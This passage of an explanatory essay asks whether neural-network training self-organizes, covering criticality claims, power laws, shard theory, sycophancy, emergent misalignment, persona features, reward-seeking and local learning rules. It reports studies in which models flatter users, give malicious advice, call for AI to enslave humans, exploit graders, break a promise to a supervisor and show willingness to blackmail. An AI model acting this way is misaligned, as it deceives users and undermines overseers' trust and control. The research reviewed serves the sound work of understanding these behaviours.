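The first paper reported that a companion study had found the "identical" signature in ordinary grokking. The second paper instead treats the opposite directions of change in *D* as evidence that both tasks are drawn toward a shared critical state at *D* = 1. But *D* continues past 1, whereas a system settles at an attractor. Any quantity that moves from 1.12 to 0.92 has to pass through 1.

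There is also a simpler reason for *D* to stay near 1. Wang defines the threshold so that every avalanche starts with a tenth of all the weights. Doubling the number of weights therefore doubles the avalanche's starting size, which by itself gives *D* = 1. Only the departure from 1 needs explaining, and correlations among the gradients are a plausible cause. The departure is a finding about how gradients change when a network learns, and perhaps a useful one, but correlations can change without a critical point.

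This setup differs a lot from a sandpile, where a single grain starts a slide and the pile reaches its critical slope without anyone choosing a new threshold at each step. The sandpile also stays critical, while Wang describes a brief reorganization. Wang also notes that the avalanches are nearly one-dimensional, unlike those in a two-dimensional sandpile, and that the range of avalanche sizes at each network size is too narrow for strict power-law tests.

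The second paper includes two good controls. Transformers that never learned to generalize kept a *D* above 1, as Wang's account requires. In the XOR study, the avalanches had fed back into training and turned the gradients by about 30 degrees, so Wang repeated the measurements on copies of the gradients, which left training undisturbed. This changed *D* by up to 0.14 for addition. Wang considers the change small, though the whole shift in *D* from before to after generalization is only 0.20.

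Wang proposes *D* as an early warning because, 100 to 200 passes in advance, it differed between runs that would later generalize and runs that wouldn't. However, calculating *D* requires runs of several sizes, not just one network. Wang also grouped the runs in this comparison by whether they eventually generalized, which a forecaster wouldn't yet know.

### What a power law can show

Power laws are easy to produce without self-organization. Suppose a monkey types at random on a keyboard with 26 letters and a space bar. Each extra letter makes a particular word 27 times rarer, but there are 26 times as many words of that length. The words' frequencies therefore follow a power law in their rank, with an exponent very close to 1, much like the words in real text.

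Touboul and Destexhe (2015), in *Power-law statistics and universal scaling in the absence of criticality*, give an example closer to neural networks. They simulated brain-like neurons in which strong inhibition keeps cutting off bursts of activity. Burst sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.42, and burst durations followed one with an exponent of 2.11, close to the theoretical values of 1.5 and 2 for a critical system. But the network recovered from a disturbance within milliseconds, whereas a system near a critical point recovers slowly, so the network was not critical. The same power laws appeared when Touboul and Destexhe replaced the neurons with independent random units, which can't organize one another because they don't interact.

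A stricter test is whether several exponents are related as theory predicts for a critical system. If the simulated network had been critical, its exponents for size and duration imply that the average size of a burst would have grown with its duration to the power (2.11 − 1)/(1.42 − 1), or 2.64. The observed exponent was 1.50, so the network failed this test, although the power laws for size and duration alone would have suggested that it was critical.

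*Multiplicative noise and heavy tails in stochastic optimization* (2020) shows that training can produce heavy tails without a critical point. If noise multiplies a weight by a random factor at each step, a run of large factors can make the weight enormous. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (2013) reviews a family of models in which an optimization principle produces power laws and the system is never critical. Optimization is an obvious rival explanation for power laws in a network trained to minimize a loss.

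Some reported power laws may not be power laws. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes how heavy tails in trained weight matrices led researchers to compare networks with physical systems near critical points. But *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) applied strict statistical tests to layers from well-known image networks, and only one layer, in AlexNet, passed. For the other layers, the tests either rejected the power law or favoured one that is cut off at large values.

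### Better controls

Training the digit networks on shuffled labels would be a simple control. A large enough network can memorize images with random labels, even though the labels no longer depend on what the digits look like. If the correlations still surge around step 37 and the power laws still appear, they come from fitting data of any kind. The equivalent control for a language model is to train it on text with its words in random order.

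Studies should run the same analysis on untrained networks, with the same inputs. Neighbouring pixels in an image tend to be alike, so even neurons with random weights will correlate to some extent. This comparison matters for Xiao and colleagues' results because, in the 1.4-billion-parameter model, the fractal relationship between distance and number of neighbours fitted slightly better at the first training step than at the last.

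A third control would give a random network the same collection of weight sizes as the trained one, layer by layer, and compare *E* in the two networks. If *E* is the same in both, it mainly measures how large the weights are rather than how they are arranged.

An even better test of *E* would remove the effect of training time. Only some seeds of the smaller Pythia models learned Baherwani and colleagues' digit-repeating task. If those seeds could be identified by their *E* at the same training step, that would be much stronger evidence than two curves that both rise during training.

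These controls can show that a pattern is learned, but loss minimization also predicts learned patterns. Researchers could test for a critical point by disturbing the weights slightly at several moments before the transition and timing the recovery, as Touboul and Destexhe did with their simulated neurons. If recovery slows as the transition approaches, and slows more in larger networks, the transition is probably a critical point. This test would take very little computing time on a digit network with 30 neurons.

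## Values that appear without being planned

Steinhardt worried more about emergent goals than emergent abilities. Since 2023, researchers have found several values in language models that no developer specified, and have offered three main explanations for them.

Suppose that a model flatters its users. An *interaction* explanation is that training built several smaller habits, such as agreeing with confident people and avoiding arguments, which together produce flattery. A *selection* explanation is that raters gave higher scores to flattering answers, or to something that usually came with flattery. A *character* explanation is that the model learned to imitate flatterers from its pretraining text, and later training made it play one by default.

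If interaction matters most, a model's values should depend on the random seed and the order of its training, and altering one habit should change others even when the training signal stays the same. If selection matters most, a trait should strengthen while it correlates with reward and stop strengthening when researchers remove the correlation. If the model takes on a ready-made character, a very brief, narrow change in training should bring in a set of traits that occur together in human writing. More than one explanation can apply to the same value, but only interaction would be self-organization in the biologists' sense.

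### Shard theory

The most explicit interaction hypothesis is shard theory, which alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in *The shard theory of human values* (2022). It is mainly a theory about people, but the podcast AXRP (2023), which interviewed Pope, described it as a perspective on AI alignment that focuses on the similarities between AI training and human learning within a lifetime.

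Pope and Turner argue that the genome can't link people's fear of death directly to the concept of death, because each brain learns that concept for itself and stores it in an unpredictable place. The genome can only supply crude rewards, such as pleasure at a sweet taste, and people must learn their values from these.

Suppose a toddler drinks juice. The reward strengthens whatever mental steps led to the juice, such as noticing the pouch and reaching for it. After many repetitions, these steps form a *shard*, a set of learned computations that influences decisions in situations like those where reward strengthened it. As the toddler learns more about the world, the juice shard can favour longer plans, like walking to the kitchen. Other shards form around other rewards, such as company or approval. When several shards are active at once, each makes some plans more likely and others less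 likely, which Pope and Turner compare to bidding.

Shards also affect what happens to the toddler next. A juice shard that leads the toddler to the kitchen results in more juice, which strengthens the shard. This positive feedback is the part of the theory that most resembles self-organization. But every shard starts with a reward, and inborn circuits in a child, or developers in the case of a model, determine when rewards occur. Shard theory is therefore partly a selection explanation too.

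The feedback loop is also missing from much of a language model's training. In pretraining, the model's learned preferences don't affect which text it sees next. A disposition can influence the experience that strengthens it only in reinforcement learning, where the model trains on its own attempts.

ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory*, compared shard theory with research on human learning. The theory's emphasis on context fits well with conditioning, but it leaves out top-down influences that may make value learning in the brain less local. This objection is stronger for neural networks, since backpropagation adjusts every weight according to one overall loss. Shard theory also doesn't define a shard mathematically, so it is hard to say what result would refute it.

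Some of the best evidence for shard theory comes from a small network that navigates mazes to find cheese, which Alex Turner and others studied in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In new mazes, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes toward the corner, depending on the layout. Changing the few parts that tracked the cheese partly redirected the network. It seemed to have several goals that depended on context, as shard theory predicts, but selection predicts this too, because heading for either the cheese or the corner had led to reward.

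Brown and Young (2026) have since studied unintended goals on a much larger scale in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and tested them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They point to salient features of the environment as an important influence on these goals.

### Selection of traits that nobody rewards

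A reward can strengthen traits it isn't aimed at. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how, using an equation that George Price published in 1970 to describe evolution:

change in average trait = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω × Δs]

Here *s* is a reply's score for the trait (say, 1 if the reply is flattering and 0 if it isn't), and ω is the reply's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The covariance, Cov(ω, s), is positive when replies with the trait become more likely. The other term covers any change in a reply's score. For flattery it is zero, because a flattering reply is flattering whichever version of the model wrote it.

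If 40% of replies are flattering and a training step makes each of them 15% more likely, the others must become 10% less likely on average. The covariance is then 0.06, and flattering replies rise to 46% of the total.

Soubki and colleagues first simulated a simple model with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each. The reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality, not on the trait. The trait spread when it was more common among good answers and declined when it was more common among bad ones. If no answer had the trait to begin with, it couldn't appear.

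Soubki and colleagues then trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included one of the four answers as someone's suggestion, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestion was right 10% to 90% of the time, depending on the run. Following suggestions is worse than guessing when they are right 10% of the time and much better when they are right 90% of the time, so the reward could favour agreement without anyone intending it. To measure sycophancy, they gave the model 512 other questions with wrong suggestions and checked whether changing the suggestion changed its answer. Sycophancy developed in some of the runs where suggestions were right at least half the time, and the Price equation tracked the change closely.

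That close match is weaker evidence for selection than it looks, because the Price equation is a mathematical identity and holds whatever made a reply more likely. If fine-tuning made a model play a villain, villainous replies would become more likely, and that change would also appear as selection in the equation. A better test is to vary how strongly the trait correlates with the reward, and the results of that test support selection.

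### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o and other models on about 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw that the assistant didn't mention. When asked questions unrelated to code, the models gave malicious advice and argued that AI should enslave humans. About 20% of GPT-4o's answers to eight selected questions were misaligned. A later version of the study, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports rates of up to 50% for some models.

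Control experiments narrow down the cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect didn't occur when the code was secure, or when it was insecure but the request presented it as educational. The educational code was just as flawed, but the user had asked for it, so learning to write insecure code isn't enough to cause the effect. The effect seems to depend on what the answer implies about whoever gives it. A programmer who quietly hands over flawed code is careless or malicious, which isn't true of a teacher who supplies a flawed example on request.

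This fits the character explanation well. Selection alone does not explain it, because the loss rewarded insecure code in both versions. An explanation based on selection would also have to account for why malice accompanies the code in only one version, and the obvious answer is that the model learned this association from human writing.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* attributes the effect to the erosion of the model's earlier safety training. That can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI researchers found similar misalignment after fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training. Their study, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), also looked for the character inside the model.

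### Persona features

Wang and colleagues first showed that the effect isn't specific to code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and it became broadly misaligned in each case. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and correct advice didn't cause misalignment.

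Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, for wrong answers. It became misaligned too. A reward is a single number, which contains much less information about how to behave than thousands of written answers, so the researchers suspect that the model already had a representation of misaligned behaviour. The phrase "bad boy persona" appeared in the reasoning of some models trained this way.

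To find such representations, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity while the model processed pretraining text, and obtained 2.1 million features. They then gave the original and fine-tuned models 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and picked the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They strengthened each feature while the original model was answering to see which made it misaligned.

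The feature that controlled misalignment most effectively was the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its change in activity perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models in the main comparison. Several other features that controlled misalignment were related to sarcasm.

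Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining teaches a model many characters, including bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens a bad character because that makes the advice more likely and so lowers the loss. The character's other traits grow stronger too. On this account, selection strengthens the character, but the link between bad car advice and bank robbery comes from pretraining.

However, the method couldn't easily have found anything else, because the autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text. It can show that fine-tuning strengthened an existing feature, but it would probably miss a new disposition that formed during fine-tuning. The evidence for a pre-existing character is good, but it doesn't rule out interaction among features. No single feature reproduced the full mix of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model, so several probably act together.

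A follow-up, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, found that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that strengthening them can re-align a model. Weakening many of them in the original model did much less to misalign it. So to become misaligned, a model may need both to lose some of its usual character and to gain a bad one, which gives the erosion account some support.

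In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on bad medical, legal or security advice produced misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with less than 1% after good advice. In the largest model, strengthening one feature raised the rate to 62%, a higher rate than fine-tuning had produced. Features chosen at random from those that had changed most had almost no effect in the three models where they tried this.

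Vetter and colleagues also tried to find where the features came from. They ran a million web documents through the models and collected the ones that activated the harmful features most. Many were about villains, domination and manipulation, and others shared only a mocking tone. If models learn bad characters from such documents, fine-tuning on these documents might bring those characters out.

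When the models were fine-tuned on the documents lightly edited into answers, they often became incoherent, but fewer than 5% of their answers were misaligned. When GPT-4o-mini instead wrote new questions and answers based on the same documents, models fine-tuned on these gave up to 10% misaligned answers, with little incoherence. The largest model gave only 4% misaligned answers when fine-tuned on question-and-answer pairs based on random documents.

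The form of the text therefore matters as well as its content. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant's role rather than creating a new one, and that a villain's monologue on a fan page would not do this. Alternatively, something about machine-written text may be responsible. Since the developers of these models haven't published their pretraining data, nobody has shown that documents like these created the features. Showing this would require adding such documents to the pretraining data or leaving them out.

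### Does misalignment appear at a threshold?

If emergent misalignment is a kind of self-organization, it might appear at a threshold. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues reported such a threshold in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They reduced the fine-tuning to a very small change, described by two lists of numbers, and still produced misaligned answers. The direction of this change turned sharply within a few training steps, and misalignment emerged at about the same time.

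Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, borrowed the idea of an order parameter from physics. Their order parameters are properties described in plain English, such as how aligned or wordy an answer is, and another language model scores them. They measured how much of the overall change in a model's answers each property accounts for. They also found that behaviour changed later than a spike in gradient size would suggest, so a sudden event inside the model may not coincide with a sudden change in what it does.

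A later attempt to reproduce the sharp turn failed. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. Every few steps, they compared the direction the weights had just moved with the direction they moved next. They found a sudden turn about 200 steps into the first round of training, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds the direction oscillated, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

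Misalignment scores also have cutoffs. Rao and colleagues counted an answer as misaligned if a grader scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. As with the arithmetic tests, a steady change could look like a jump when it crosses a cutoff.

When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training data, misaligned answers appeared only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the toxic persona feature was already more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero. This resembles Turing's pattern growing before an observer can detect it. It could also mean that the feature responds steadily to the data and the test misses weak effects. So far, the evidence for a real threshold in emergent misalignment is weak, although the misalignment itself has appeared in many models.

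### Preventing and reversing misalignment

If a narrow dataset brings out an existing character, a small amount of different data might suppress it again. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model fine-tuned on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. About 120 examples reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%, even though it had nothing to do with code. But the model trained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code, so the broad misalignment had faded more than the narrow habit that caused it.

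Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery, after just 40 examples of safe financial advice, and the model stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they made the lengths similar, most of the apparent rapid recovery disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. Wang and colleagues' result may not have the same problem, but short experiments of this kind clearly need to control for length.

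Vetter and colleagues list three defences that work during fine-tuning itself: mixing in safety data, removing an unwanted concept from the model's internal activity, and inoculation prompting. In *inoculation prompting*, developers add an instruction asking for the bad behaviour to the training examples, and leave it out when people use the model. As in the educational control, the bad answers then look like obedience rather than a sign of bad character. The training signal rewards nearly the same answers with and without the instruction, so the success of inoculation prompting supports the character explanation.

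Removing bad examples from the training data can fail to remove an unwanted trait. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026), from Google DeepMind, examines unwanted traits in a version of Gemini trained on another model's answers, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail people in a contrived test. For each of these two traits, the researchers found a small set of prompts where having a different model write the answers removed the trait, but dropping the prompts from the training data did not. Gemini could apparently still learn the trait from the rest of the first model's answers, though the researchers couldn't identify which examples carried it.

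This is hard to explain by simple selection, in which a few bad examples reward a trait and removing them should stop it. It's less surprising if every answer contains some evidence about what sort of assistant wrote it. Engels and Nanda list this among seven possible explanations and do not settle on one.

### Coherent preferences

Emergent misalignment requires someone to fine-tune a model on bad data. Mantas Mazeika, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues claim in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that ordinary models also develop values of their own, and that these values become more coherent as models become more capable.

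They asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes and tested whether the choices fitted a single scale of value, or utility. Choices vary a little from one attempt to the next, so the method gives each outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ². The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If A and B have the same average utility, the probability is 0.5. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are. More capable models generally fitted it better. Some models' choices also implied that lives in different countries were worth different amounts, which presumably no developer wanted.

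Greater coherence needn't mean that new values have formed. Suppose a model ranks A above B and B above C, with equal gaps between them and equal variances. If it picks the better of two neighbouring outcomes 60% of the time, its choices across the three pairs will form a cycle (such as A over B, B over C and C over A) about 22% of the time. Guessing would give 25%. If it picks the better one 90% of the time, the figure falls to about 1.4%. The ranking is the same in both cases and only the noise differs. A larger model that reads questions more carefully could therefore look more coherent without any change in what it prefers.

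Critics also doubt that the preferences are stable. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that models' answers to questions about cultural values varied greatly with the format of the question. A preference that changes with the wording of a question is not a value in the sense of a stable tendency across many situations. A good test would fit the utilities to a model's choices under one wording and use them to predict its choices under another or, better still, its actions as an agent.

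This evidence is consistent with all three explanations. Interaction between separate preferences could resolve conflicts and make them more consistent. Raters may reward consistent answers. Human writing also reflects people's fairly consistent preferences, which a better model will imitate better. *Utility Engineering* does show that training can change a model's preferences, since a model trained toward the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly became less politically biased.

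### Reward-seeking

The evidence for selection is strongest in reinforcement learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reinforcement learning teaches models to do whatever they believe their grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else.

A model may act on a belief about its grader without mentioning it, so asking the model isn't a reliable test. Højmark and colleagues instead changed the belief by fine-tuning one copy of a model on invented articles and textbooks. These implied that graders reward a certain style of code, while another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite style. They trained a second copy on documents implying the reverse. The *grader gap* is how often the first copy uses the style minus how often the second does. If the first uses it 70% of the time and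 the second 20%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the model followed the other authority's preference instead.

Using two copies rules out some simpler explanations. If the articles merely made the style more familiar, both copies would use it more, and the gap would stay near zero.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow as training went on. When they set two other authorities against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the gap between them stayed small, so the later versions had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

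The same thing happened with honesty in one test, where a model had to promise its supervisor not to use a certain tool but couldn't finish its task without it. What the model had learned about the grader had little effect on whether the early version broke the promise, but a large effect on whether the late version did. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper, reports that reward-seeking increased on some but not all coding and alignment tasks.

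Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models whose dispositions they already knew. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to exploit flaws in its grading. That version had an average gap of 86 points on one coding style, compared with 33 for the original. Models trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each favoured the party they were trained to please on short programming tasks.

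These results favour selection, because the disposition grew during training that rewards high scores. They don't rule out the character explanation, since models learn what a grader is partly from their pretraining text. But the tests provide little evidence about interaction, because they compare whole models rather than their parts.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project by vigji (2026), repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. It found no such effect, so reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking, at least not to a degree that this test detects.

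Theories of how traits spread during training may help explain the difference. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues present a quantitative framework for the training pressures that make a trait more common. *Physics of RL* proposes that more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

A made-up example shows why. Suppose that each round of training doubles the weight of every strategy that succeeds. In 20 rounds on a single task, a narrow trick for that task and a general habit of working out what the grader wants both double 20 times, so whichever was more common at the start stays ahead. If the 20 rounds are split equally among four tasks, each task's narrow trick doubles only five times, while the general habit still doubles 20 times. Even if the habit started 10,000 times rarer than each trick,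 it would end up about three times as common as each one.

The toy model in *Physics of RL* is more careful, and it also shows that enough variety can make up for a low starting probability. Both calculations assume that the general habit works on every task and that the model tries it often enough for the reward to strengthen it, which isn't guaranteed for a habit that starts out rare. Nobody has yet shown that Olmo 3's training was too narrow to produce reward-seeking.

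This kind of selection resembles self-organization. A strategy that is already common earns more reward and becomes even more common, while competing strategies become less common. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls this a rich-get-richer process. Small differences at the start can therefore have large effects, as they did in Turing's cells. Unlike self-organization, though, this selection relies on an external grader to determine what counts as success.

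### When a model chooses its own reward

In an October 2026 experiment, a small language model, Qwen3.5-2B, chose its own rewards instead of relying on an outside grader (*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong, 2026). The model answered 2,400 prompts, mostly about itself or about moral dilemmas. It gave each answer a reward from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and reinforcement learning then made high-scoring answers more likely.

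Zhong ran this 60 times, using two versions of the request for a score. Every run started from the same model and used the same prompt order, but no two ended up quite alike. One model wrote that it loved the universe, another wrote as a Party loyalist, and another wrote only that its answer deserved full marks. The original model always answered that it was Qwen and had no feelings. After training, many versions answered that they had feelings, though a number of them also began answering "yes" to almost any question.

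Of all the experiments on values, this one comes closest to self-organization. The model scored its own answers, and small random differences between runs grew into different characters. The other two explanations also apply, since reinforcement learning did the selecting and characters like the Party loyalist surely owe something to the pretraining text. Zhong calls it a toy project and didn't test most of the design choices. Random drift might also have pushed the runs apart, without any feedback from the model's scores. Repeating the experiment with random scores would help distinguish drift from feedback. If the models still developed such distinct characters, the self-assigned scores didn't produce them.

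## Whether training has a central controller

In Zhong's experiment, a model scored its own answers, but reinforcement learning still turned those scores into changes to the whole model. Under Seeley's test, control is centralized if a central body gathers information, makes a decision and sends out instructions. Every training step resembles this to some degree, regardless of where the scores come from.

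How closely training resembles self-organization depends on three questions that are easy to confuse: whether each weight changes using only information from its neighbours, whether all the weights change according to one objective, and whether anyone specifies the resulting pattern. The answers can differ within one system. For example, termites building around their queen use only local information, but the queen determines the shape of the wall.

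### Backpropagation in a chain of two weights

A very small network shows where the information comes from. An input of 1 passes through a first weight of 0.5 to a hidden neuron, then through a second weight of 2 to the output, so the hidden neuron's activity is 0.5 and the output is 1. If the target is 2 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 0.5.

Backpropagation first works out how the loss depends on each neuron's activity, starting at the output and moving backward:

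∂L/∂vᵢ = Σⱼ ∂L/∂vⱼ × ∂vⱼ/∂vᵢ

Here vᵢ is the activity of neuron *i*, and the sum runs over the neurons *j* that it feeds. The slope for a weight *w* on a connection into neuron *j* is then

∂L/∂w = ∂L/∂vⱼ × ∂vⱼ/∂w

In the chain, the slope at the output is the output minus the target, or −1. The second weight multiplies an activity of 0.5, so its slope is −1 × 0.5, or −0.5. The second weight doubles the error signal as it passes back to the hidden neuron, giving −2. Since the input is 1, the first weight's slope is also −2. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.7 and 2.05, and the output rises from 1 to 1.435.

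The first weight's slope changes if something elsewhere in the network changes:

| Situation | Output | Slope for the first weight |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | −2 |
| Target is 0 | 1 | +2 |
| Second weight is 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Second weight is −2 | −1 | +6 |

The first weight should increase in the first case, decrease in the second and fourth, and stay the same in the third. The input, the first weight and the hidden neuron's activity are the same in all four cases, so they can't determine how the weight should change. *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) calls backpropagation inherently non-local because each weight's update depends on information from every layer downstream.

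Still, this isn't quite central control, because the loss produces an error only at the output, and the weights in between determine how that error changes before it reaches an earlier layer. The parts of the network influence one another's changes, which is why growth in one layer of a deep linear network speeds up growth in the other.

### Other controls over the whole network

Backpropagation is only one of the global influences on a training run. Many developers also use gradient clipping, which limits the overall size of a step. In the chain, the two slopes have a combined length of √(2² + 0.5²), or 2.06. If the limit is 1, clipping shrinks them to −0.97 and −0.24. In a large model, clipping makes the change in each weight depend on the slopes of all the others, including those in unconnected parts of the network.

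Developers also usually vary the learning rate on a schedule, so the same weights and batch of data would produce a large step early in training and a small one near the end. The formal definition in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Self-Organisation* (Rosas, Mediano and colleagues, 2018) requires a self-organizing system to be autonomous, with no "mastermind" guiding it from outside. One necessary condition is that the same state always develops in the same way, whenever it occurs. A learning-rate schedule violates this condition unless one counts the training step number as part of the system.

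People also select the training text, and in later stages they rate the model's answers. *Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) describes how OpenAI researchers, around 2022, built a preference model that predicts human ratings and used it for reinforcement learning on a GPT model. This single model can then score every answer in a training run. Developers decide when to stop training and which saved version of the network to keep, after seeing how each version behaves as a whole.

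Some of these controls specify what the network should do much more closely than others. A learning rate affects everything without favouring any particular output, rather like the heat under a pan of oil, whereas a rating favours one answer over another.

### Local routes to the same gradients

Defenders of the self-organization view have a good reply to the non-locality objection. In the first equation above, a neuron's slope depends only on the slopes of the neurons it feeds and on its connections to them, so computing it does not require access to the whole network. On this account, backpropagation passes messages between neighbours, as fish in a school do.

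Eaton (2022), in *Belief propagation generalizes backpropagation*, made the point precise. Belief propagation is a method for working out probabilities in which directly connected nodes exchange messages. Eaton converted each step of a network's calculation into such a node and attached to the output a factor that favours high values. The messages that travel backward then contain backpropagation's slopes. If the quantity to maximize in the two-weight chain is minus the loss, the message that reaches the hidden neuron is

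exp(−½(2 − 2h)²)

where *h* is the hidden neuron's activity. At *h* = 0.5, the slope of the message's logarithm is 2, which is backpropagation's −2 with the sign reversed. But of the two 2s inside the brackets, the first is the target and the second is the second weight. The message takes a local route, but what it carries comes from the far end of the network.

Other methods do without a separate backward pass. Predictive coding began as a theory of the brain. In its network version, each neuron's activity is predicted from the neurons that feed it, and its error is the difference between the actual and predicted activity. The method fixes the output at the target and lets the other activities adjust until the total squared error is as small as possible. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*, compare the error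 to tension in a chain. Backpropagation puts all the tension at the output end and passes it back link by link, while predictive coding lets it spread until it balances. They derived that, in any network made of differentiable steps, each error settles at the slope backpropagation would compute. Several standard kinds of network that they trained with predictive coding performed as well as versions trained by backpropagation.

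For the two-weight chain, the match is exact only if the predictions stay at their original values while the errors settle. If the predictions move too, the hidden neuron settles at 0.9 and the method gives slopes with the right signs but much too small in magnitude, at −0.40 and −0.18 instead of −2 and −0.5.

*Equilibrium propagation* narrows this gap by pulling on the output only weakly. The network first settles with no target at all. A small force then nudges the output toward the target, and the network settles again. Each weight changes according to the difference between the two settled states, divided by the strength of the nudge λ. For the chain, this gives:

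| Strength of nudge (λ) | Hidden neuron settles at | Slope, first weight | Slope, second weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | −0.40 | −0.18 |
| 0.1 | 0.643 | −1.43 | −0.46 |
| 0.01 | 0.519 | −1.92 | −0.50 |
| 0.001 | 0.502 | −1.99 | −0.50 |

Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Backpropagation at the Infinitesimal Inference Limit of Energy-Based Models*, explain why this works. The activities settle so as to minimize an energy, which has two parts:

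E = internal energy + λ × loss

Once the network has settled without a target, the internal energy no longer pushes the activities. When the nudge begins, the first movement therefore comes from the loss alone and follows the gradients backpropagation would compute. As the network moves further, the internal energy pushes back more and the match with backpropagation gets worse. The same argument covers predictive coding and the older method of contrastive Hebbian learning. *Equilibrium Propagation for Non-Conservative Systems* (2026) likewise describes the result as an exact gradient from purely local computations.

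Even this rule is not fully local. Each weight update combines activity from two different moments, so the rule is local in space but not in time, as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) points out, though a later variant fixes this. Standard equilibrium propagation also needs symmetric weights, according to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), so each connection must be equally strong in both directions. Something must also switch the whole network from the free phase to the nudged phase.

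These methods have also been hard to scale up, and the two examples here are not close to the scale of a language model. *μPC* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) uses predictive coding to train networks of up to 128 layers, but on simple classification tasks. *PotentialEP* (2026) applies equilibrium propagation to models that generate images at the scale of CIFAR, a standard collection of tiny photographs.

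### Language models without a global gradient

A different approach cuts the backward signal instead of imitating it. Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SOLO*, split 24-layer language models into two or four modules and passed no gradient between them. Each module got its own small prediction head, which tried to predict the same next token as the full network. They trained models of up to 2 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. For the largest, the results were:

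| Training method | Perplexity on WikiText (lower is better) | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 20.93 | 46.1% |
| Two modules | 21.57 | 45.8% |
| Four modules | 22.21 | 45.3% |

So a language model of this size can do nearly as well without one gradient coordinating all its layers. (The extra heads make training with two modules about 11 to 13% more expensive per token, so the comparison is slightly generous to the method.)

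This training is still much more centralized than a school of fish, however. Backpropagation still runs inside each module, which contains 6 or 12 layers. All the modules also have the same target, so removing the global gradient replaces one controller with two or four that train toward that target. The method also works best with a central broadcast, in which each head makes its predictions through a copy of the final module's readout, the matrix that turns activity into a score for every token. In a small model, replacing separately learned readouts with this shared one raised the similarity between the modules' gradients and those from backpropagation through the whole network from 0.52 to 0.70, on a scale where 1 means the same direction.

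*Local learning is all you need* (2026) reports a case closer to unplanned coordination. Gradients didn't flow between levels of its networks, which were inspired by predictive coding, so no mechanism ensured that an update at one level would help the others. The networks still formed rich, layered representations of their inputs.

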